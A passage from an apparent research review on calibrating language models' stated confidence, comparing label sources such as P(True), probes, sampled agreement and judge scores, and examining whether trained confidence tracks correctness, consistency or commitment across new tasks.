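P(a)^(1/τ) / [P(a)^(1/τ) + sum over rivals of P(r)^(1/τ)]

where P is P(True) and τ is a temperature that spreads the values out or pulls them together. With τ at 1 and four rivals, a model that gives all five answers 0.9 gets a label of 0.2, however sure it sounded about its own. If the rivals get only 0.1 each, the label is 0.69.

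The model states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, and the software averages over the probabilities of the ten digits to get a value c. When c and the label differ by more than one step on this scale, a small set of added weights learns to move c towards

c + 0.5 × (label − c, limited to between −0.15 and 0.15)

If the model states 0.9 and the label is 0.3, the target is 0.825. Moving the target only slightly toward the label limits the harm from any one bad label. The labels come from the model's original weights, which never change, so training can't corrupt the labels. To save computation, SECL trains for only 50 questions at a time, starting when a shift in the model's token entropy suggests that the topic has changed.

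Hedna and colleagues ran four small models on 2,000 questions, 500 each from sets on school mathematics, general knowledge, school science and popular misconceptions. Cells with three values give the figures for stated confidence before training, the label itself, and stated confidence with SECL.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | SECL's Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 / 0.065 / 0.050 | 0.510 / 0.694 / 0.587 | 0.241 | 0.244 |
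| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 / 0.120 / 0.083 | 0.684 / 0.718 / 0.643 | 0.222 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 / 0.141 / 0.056 | 0.558 / 0.650 / 0.548 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 / 0.154 / 0.110 | 0.600 / 0.675 / 0.521 | 0.251 | 0.223 |

ECE fell by 56% to 78% while the models trained on only 6% to 26% of the questions. SECL ends up with a lower ECE than its own label, as Hedna and colleagues stress, but it ranks answers worse than the label on all four models, and on three of them worse than the stated confidence did before training. Its Brier scores are close to the constant forecast's or worse. The models mostly learned a better average level of confidence.

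The clearest example is the questions about misconceptions, where Llama 3.2-3B's ECE fell from 0.372 to 0.068. The label separated right answers from wrong ones well on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.818, but the trained model's AUROC was 0.454, slightly worse than chance.

The gains also depend on the order and length of the stream. With the four sets in reverse order, ECE fell by 16% to 60%. When Hedna and colleagues doubled the length of the stream, Phi 3.5-Mini's ECE ended at 0.259, worse than the 0.192 without SECL.

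In another experiment, agreement among ten sampled answers replaced the P(True) label, and Llama 3.2-3B's ECE rose to 0.432, two and a half times its value before training. Hedna and colleagues argue that a student takes on the calibration of its label, and that agreement is an overconfident label. But the agreement scores had an ECE of only 0.093, so most of the error must have arisen in training. Agreement also worked far better as a label for Probe-SD's comparison student, whose ECE on TriviaQA was 0.063. The training method evidently matters as much as the quality of the label.

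### What training can correct without an answer key

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train models for self-consistency, so that a model's responses to related inputs agree with each other. For example, a model's answer to a factual question shouldn't change because the user has expressed an opinion. A program or another model can often check such agreement without knowing the right answer. Calibration is an exception in their scheme because it requires stated confidence to match the share of the model's answers that are correct. They point out that the model cannot compute this share without an outside source of truth.

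However it is designed, a training method that never consults an answer key cannot guarantee that a model's confidence is calibrated. Suppose a model answers a list of questions for which there are two possible answer keys. Its answers, P(True) and activations are the same whichever key is correct, so the method makes the same updates in both cases. If the trained model assigns 0.8 confidence to a group of answers, and 80% of them are right under one key but only 50% under the other, its confidence is calibrated under the first key and much too high under the second.

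SECL works to the extent that P(True) already agrees with the facts, and Hedna and colleagues needed correct answers to show that it did. They excluded a fifth model, Qwen2.5-3B, from their test of the method because its label had an ECE of at least 0.257, compared with 0.247 for its stated confidence. They also seem to have used correct answers to tune the label. For each of the other four models, the chosen τ gave the label its lowest ECE among the values tested. The choice matters a great deal, since Llama 3.2-3B's label has an ECE of 0.065 at τ = 0.7 and 0.247 at τ = 3.

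The calibration of P(True) varies widely between models. On a set of school science questions, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.06 to 0.08 for Phi-2, a small older model, and 0.32 to 0.34 for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) also builds its training data without reference answers, but it aims to correct P(True) because the raw value is often too high for wrong answers.

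Even without an answer key, training can teach a model to state a confidence that reflects a good internal estimate, so that the estimate doesn't have to be computed every time. SECL uses the equivalent of 1.8 to 4.6 passes through the network per question, compared with 6 to compute the label. Training can also remove contradictions, such as high confidence in several answers that can't all be true, but this doesn't ensure that the confidence is at the right level. A model that stated 0.2 for each of five options would be consistent, but its confidence would be of no use for choosing between them. Pres and colleagues warn of such uninformative solutions and recommend combining consistency with ordinary training.

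A model's consistent false beliefs are the hardest case, and grading against correct answers helps less with them than one might hope. On multiple-choice questions where Qwen3-14B picked the same wrong answer under every ordering of the options, Xi and colleagues found average confidence between 0.65 and 0.89 from every source they tried, including 0.67 from the probe. If nothing inside the model distinguishes these errors from correct answers, a calibrated model has to give both the same confidence. Graded examples can at least be used to set that confidence to the share of these indistinguishable answers that are correct.

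### A judge's scores as the label

For essays and advice, a stronger model's scores can replace the answer key. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a response and then predict how a judge, GPT-5.4, would score it. The judge gives each response five scores from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

Self-Evaluation Elicitation alternates between two kinds of training. The first uses GRPO to reward the model both for answers that the judge rates highly and for predicting the judge's ratings accurately. The second replaces the model's predictions with the judge's actual scores and trains the model on those numbers alone, so it doesn't directly change how the model answers. The selection of examples favours rare scores, because a model that saw mostly middling scores would learn to always predict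 a middling score.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues measure what they call calibration as

(1 − average error / 9)²

where the error is the distance between the predicted and actual scores. On the HelpSteer2 test set, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 0.632 when it had only seen a few examples in its prompt. After 15 rounds on the same 160 training examples, it scored 0.731. In rough terms, its average error fell from 1.8 points to 1.3. An adapted version of RLCR reached 0.675 with about 5,000 examples. They infer that the base model could already predict the judge and that training only brought this ability out. The high starting score supports them, though a model that always guessed the judge's typical scores might also do fairly well.

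A predicted 8 for correctness is a forecast of GPT-5.4's score, not the probability that the response is right, so accurate predictions are not calibration in the sense of ECE. If the judge gives a fluent false claim a high score, the best prediction is also a high score, and the reward for ratings encourages the model to write more such claims. Predictions also came closer to the scores of two judges not used in training, with agreement rising from 0.585 to 0.670 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model therefore learned more than one judge's habits, but language models can share mistakes, and the study includes no human ratings. To turn the predicted scores into probabilities of being right, a developer would need to compare them with graded answers.

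### The sources compared

The ECE figures below come from different models and tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Label | Needs correct answers? | Calibration of the label | Result in the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate over several answers | Yes, for every training question | Closest to real accuracy on the training questions | ECE 0.093 on the training task, 0.227 on new tests (Xi and colleagues) |
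| Probe score | Yes, to fit the probe | ECE 0.015 on the training task, 0.014 to 0.078 on new tests | ECE 0.024 on the training task, 0.113 on new tests (Xi and colleagues) |
| "Yes" or "no" for each answer, with cross-entropy | Yes, for every answer | A mark and not a probability | ECE 0.034 on the training tasks (Xie and colleagues) |
| Agreement among sampled answers | No | ECE 0.093 for Llama 3.2-3B | ECE 0.063 on the training task and 0.236 on new tests in one method, 0.432 in another (Xi and colleagues; Hedna and colleagues) |
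| P(True) compared with rival answers | Not for training, but apparently to choose τ | ECE 0.065 to 0.154 | ECE 0.050 to 0.110, with weaker ranking than the label (Hedna and colleagues) |
| A judge's scores | No, but needs a stronger model | Not a probability of being right | Closer predictions of the judge; ECE does not apply (Zhang, Shan and colleagues) |

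## What the trained confidence tracks, and how far it carries to new tasks

A fall in ECE shows that a model's confidence has moved closer to its accuracy, but not what the confidence is based on. It may reflect the model's judgment of whether a particular answer is right, what the model has learned about how often it succeeds on that kind of question, or how consistently it gives the same answer. All three can produce similar confidence scores on familiar questions. The scores differ on questions where the model keeps making the same mistake, and such questions may be more common on new tasks.

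### The same wrong answer nine times out of ten

Suppose a model answers a four-option question ten times, choosing the same wrong option nine times and the right one once. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, measure consistency as

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's choices. The result is 0 if the model chooses every option equally often and 1 if it always chooses the same one. Here H is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325 and ln 4 is 1.386, so consistency is 0.766. It would also be 0.766 if the model had chosen the right option nine times, because the formula ignores which option is right.

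| Confidence based on | Nine wrong answers | One right answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of each answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Success rate on the question | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Consistency | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.53 |

Confidence based on consistency can still look well calibrated over many questions. Suppose the model splits its answers nine to one between two options on each of 100 questions, and the option it favours is right on 80 of them. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, so stating a confidence of 0.766 every time gives an ECE of only 0.03. Yet 18 of every 26 wrong answers come from the 20 questions where it favours the wrong option. On a new subject where the favoured option is right only half the time, accuracy falls to 50%, and stating 0.766 gives an ECE of 0.27.

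### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, to predict their accuracy on a question before answering it. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers science and other academic subjects, a collection of medical exam questions, and generated arithmetic problems such as 48,213 × 87. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic each had four-option and ten-option versions, for a total of five datasets.

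The models answered without writing out reasoning, so the researchers could read off the probability of every option instead of sampling answers. Accuracy on a question is the probability the model gives to the right option. They computed consistency by applying the formula above to all the option probabilities.

The researchers then added a small set of trainable weights and a probe on the network's last layer. Training reduced the squared difference between the probe's output and the original model's accuracy on each question, so a question that the model reliably got wrong had a target near 0. The trained copy only predicts confidence and can no longer answer questions.

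The tests used whole topics that were kept out of training, including philosophy and history from MMLU-Pro and ophthalmology from the medical set. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy on these topics was 0.04. After training, the correlation between the probe's confidence and accuracy was 0.73. Part of the difference may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of taking it from the models' text.

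The probe's output often followed consistency more closely than the accuracy it was trained to predict. These are the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Trained and tested on | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, four options | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, four options | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the model's confidence was about right where it usually chose the right option, but far too high on many questions where it almost always chose the same wrong one. Its confidence also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options. A signal that tracked only how consistently the model answers would have the same floor, because it is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the options. To predict a lower accuracy, the model would have to detect that its favoured option is wrong.

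The other models showed a similar pattern. On MMLU-Pro and the medical questions, the correlation with consistency was higher than the correlation with accuracy by 0.12 on average. On arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was higher by 0.27.

### Why arithmetic was different

The arithmetic test used multiplication by a one-digit number. Training had included harder multiplication, as well as addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers, so the test questions closely resembled the training questions. Philosophy differs much more from the other subjects in MMLU-Pro. Yax and colleagues therefore suspected that confidence follows accuracy only on questions similar to the training data.

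Every trained model was tested on all five datasets. For models trained on arithmetic, confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on the other subjects. For models trained on MMLU-Pro or medicine, it tracked consistency on all five datasets, including arithmetic. So arithmetic questions alone do not make a model's confidence track accuracy.

The researchers also measured how similar each test question was to its 100 nearest training questions. The less similar the question, the more closely the model's confidence matched its consistency rather than its accuracy (correlation 0.49). This correlation pools arithmetic with the other subjects, so part of it may reflect differences between subjects rather than similarity to the training questions.

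The changes during training support this more clearly. On MMLU-Pro and medicine, confidence at first followed consistency on both training and test questions. After several passes through the data, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the test questions. The models had apparently memorised which training questions they got wrong. This fits Xi and colleagues' explanation of why students trained on success rates did poorly on new tests.

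A probe on the last layer might just pick up the option probabilities the network is about to output, so Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. Its correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but confidence on MMLU-Pro and medicine still followed consistency as before. On arithmetic, where confidence had followed accuracy more closely than consistency, the gap shrank from 0.27 to 0.02. Information about consistency is evidently available well before the output, while matching accuracy seems to depend on later layers.

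Yax and colleagues compare the consistency signal to first-person knowledge, because it draws on the model's own state and is available for any question. They compare learned success rates to third-person knowledge, which an observer could gain by watching the model answer questions. An observer who has only watched the model do arithmetic has little basis for predicting how well it will do in medicine.

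These results are correlations, so they don't show how well calibrated the models were. If a model can tell only how consistent its answers are, it minimizes the squared-error loss by stating its average accuracy at that level of consistency. Such a model is calibrated on the training subjects even though it misses every repeated error. Its calibration fails on a new subject if repeated errors are more common there, as in the example of the 100 questions. The experiment also covered only multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning.

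### Judging the question or the answer

A confidence stated before answering can't distinguish between two answers to the same question, so Yax and colleagues' experiment could not test whether training teaches a model to judge a particular answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence before and after solving. On maths, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC was 0.50 before and 0.79 after, while the gains on factual recall were modest. Asking for confidence beforehand therefore probably loses little information on factual questions, but it may lose a great deal on maths.

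A higher AUROC after solving could mean that the model has judged its answer, or that it found the question hard while working through it, which would lower its confidence in any answer, right or wrong.

A model can state its confidence after an answer without basing that confidence on the answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this in models that read both images and text by swapping parts of a response for quite different ones. Before calibration training, swapping the answer left the distribution of stated confidence almost unchanged in 58% to 72% of cases. After training with a method designed to tie confidence to the parts of the response, this rose to between 78% and 89%. Swapping the reasoning also made less difference after training. This suggests that the trained confidence depended mostly on the question, at least in these models.

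Text models show something similar. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions with the same reward as RLCR. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. Giving every answer a confidence of 35.8%, the trained model's accuracy, would produce a Brier score of 0.230.

They also sampled several answers to each question. The correlation between the model's confidence and its success rate on the question rose from 0.180 to 0.524, while the typical spread of its confidence across answers to the same question fell from 0.121 to 0.062. Some of the lost spread was probably noise, but a model that had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones should still give them different confidences when it produces both for the same question.

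The trained confidence also adjusted only partly to how hard a test was. Average confidence in this breakdown is calculated from the figures for right and wrong answers.

| Test | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 14.4% | 23% | 0.089 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.0% | 44% | 0.164 |
| HotpotQA | 35.6% | 38% | 0.085 |
| Natural Questions | 48.2% | 50% | 0.033 |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 48% | 0.211 |

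The model's average stated confidence was nearly the same on 2WikiMultihopQA and TriviaQA, although it was right more than twice as often on TriviaQA. It was overconfident on 2WikiMultihopQA and underconfident on TriviaQA.

### What changes inside the model

Guo and colleagues claim that training sharpens a weak confidence signal already present in the model. They compared the network before and after training in three ways:

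- They compared the probabilities of each token in a response. The clear change was at the digits of the stated confidence, while the reasoning tokens hardly changed.
- They applied the network's output layer to the activations of earlier layers, to see which digit each layer favoured. Before training, right and wrong answers both ended up mostly at high digits. After training, the late layers steered many of the wrong answers to low digits.
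- They measured how similarly the two versions arranged their activations at the confidence digits. The similarity score stayed close to its maximum of 1 in every layer.

They also trained the model to write a special marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a step. That training changed the weights by a similar amount but altered the late-layer activations much more, so the high similarity for stated confidence doesn't simply reflect a small change to the weights.

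This evidence makes it unlikely that the model built an entirely new way of judging its answers, but it is weaker evidence about what the existing signal contains. The overall arrangement of activations can stay the same while one small but important direction changes, and training could sharpen a signal about question difficulty or consistency just as it could sharpen one about correctness. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't prove that the model's stated confidence is its true probability of being right.

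Other work also finds a confidence signal in models without this training. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that changing the activations just after an answer affected the confidence a model stated, but changing those just before the answer, which produce its first token, did not. The paper concludes that stated confidence comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, not from the token probabilities, though a false answer can also fit a question well.

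### Confidence as readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that this evaluation mainly reflects whether the model will stand by its answer. Kumaran tested eight models as their developers had released them. Each model first answered a question and stated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to say "I don't know". The first stage did not mention this choice.

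Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across all models, tests and prompts. In the four models without long reasoning, Kumaran also measured the probability of the chosen option's letter. This probability predicted the choice and correctness about equally well. It predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

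If a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will perfectly predict whether it answers, even if that confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. To address this objection to the comparison, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. If stated confidence were just a noisier version of the same estimate, the remainder should predict nothing. It still predicted whether the model answered, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not whether the answer was correct, at 0.49. The test assumes that the option probabilities capture most of the model's information about correctness, which is more doubtful for reasoning models.

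Activations in Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, are consistent with this. A probe on the activations immediately after the answer predicted the model's later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with low stated confidence made the model abstain more often.

The same pattern can appear when a user replies. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a hidden-state probe tracked the truth less well after the user's message but better predicted whether the model would keep its answer. Over the same exchange, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.564 to 0.729, while that of the answer's token probability fell from about 0.85 to 0.630. A confidence measure validated on single questions may therefore measure something different later in a conversation.

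Kumaran's results concern models without calibration training, so they don't show that trained confidence has the same fault. They do make consistency look like a more useful signal. The probability of the chosen option is closely related to consistency, since both are high when the model puts most of its probability on one option. A model that learns to report something close to that probability would judge correctness better than most of the models in Kumaran's tests.

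### What consistency is still good for

Several trained models keep part of their improvement on new tasks. RLCR roughly halved ECE on unfamiliar tests, CaOPD helped clearly in one direction of transfer and little in the other, and Probe-SD's best students still beat a constant forecast. These results are compatible with a model that reports how consistent its answers are, because that signal is available on any subject and tends to be higher for right answers. Probe-SD's probe was weak at ranking several answers to the same question, which suggests that much of what carries over is information about the question rather than the particular answer.

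This kind of signal is useful for deciding when to abstain. In the earlier example, the model was right on 74% of 100 questions. Suppose we add 100 more on which it spreads its answers evenly over four options and is right 25% of the time. Its accuracy is 49.5% if it answers everything, and 74% on the questions it answers if it abstains on the inconsistent half. Raising the consistency threshold further can't filter out the wrong answers the model repeats, because its consistency is the same on all the remaining questions.

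ECE may fail to show this advantage. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, an internal signal and agreement among sampled answers. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, but agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution is the part of the Brier score that rewards separating likely successes from likely failures. An example is the 0.04 by which Model C beat the constant forecast in the first section. The comparison used different questions for each signal, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

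Consistency may also become less useful as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that inconsistent errors become much rarer in larger models, while errors that a model repeats across samples stay about as common or increase. All four types of error detector it examined performed poorly on the repeated errors. Adding a probe on a second model's hidden states helped, because different models often repeat different mistakes.

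### A test that separates the explanations

Researchers can test what a trained model's confidence tracks by sampling several answers to each question, asking for a confidence after each answer, and comparing the confidences within each question. AUROC computed over all the answers together can be high even when confidence doesn't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. The model gets nine answers right on the first question and one on the second. Every answer to the first question has a score of 1, and every answer to the second has a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5 because all ten answers have the same score. If the scores were 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the AUROCs would be unchanged and ECE would be zero.

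The paper computes AUROC separately for each question that has both right and wrong answers, then averages the results. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar measure, the share of pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question in which the right answer has the higher confidence. It points out that confidence is useless for weighting votes if it is the same for every answer to a question.

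Even this average can mislead if confidence follows the share of samples that agree with each answer. In the repeated-error example, the wrong answers would each get a confidence of 0.9 and the right one 0.1, so the AUROC within that question would be 0. It would be 1 for a question where the majority answer is right. Researchers should therefore report results separately for questions where the majority is right and questions where it is wrong. The last column of the table compares average confidence between these two groups, using only questions with equal consistency.

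| Confidence based on | AUROC within a question, majority right | AUROC within a question, majority wrong | Average confidence at equal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of each answer | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Higher where the majority is right |
| Success rate on the question | 0.5 | 0.5 | Higher where the majority is right |
| Consistency on the question | 0.5 | 0.5 | Same in both groups |
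| Agreement with each answer | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Same in both groups |

The test questions should come from subjects unlike those in the training data, since a model can memorise its success rates on familiar subjects. These comparisons should also include ECE and the Brier score, because AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

Within-question AUROC leaves out any question where all ten answers are wrong, because there is no correct answer to compare them with. It therefore misses the model's most persistent errors. Researchers can test these questions by replacing the model's answer with the correct one and asking for its confidence again. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and also substituted other plausible wrong answers. It concluded that confidence depends on the answer the model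 has committed to and hardly at all on whether that answer is true. Repeating the experiment before and after calibration training would show whether the training changes this.
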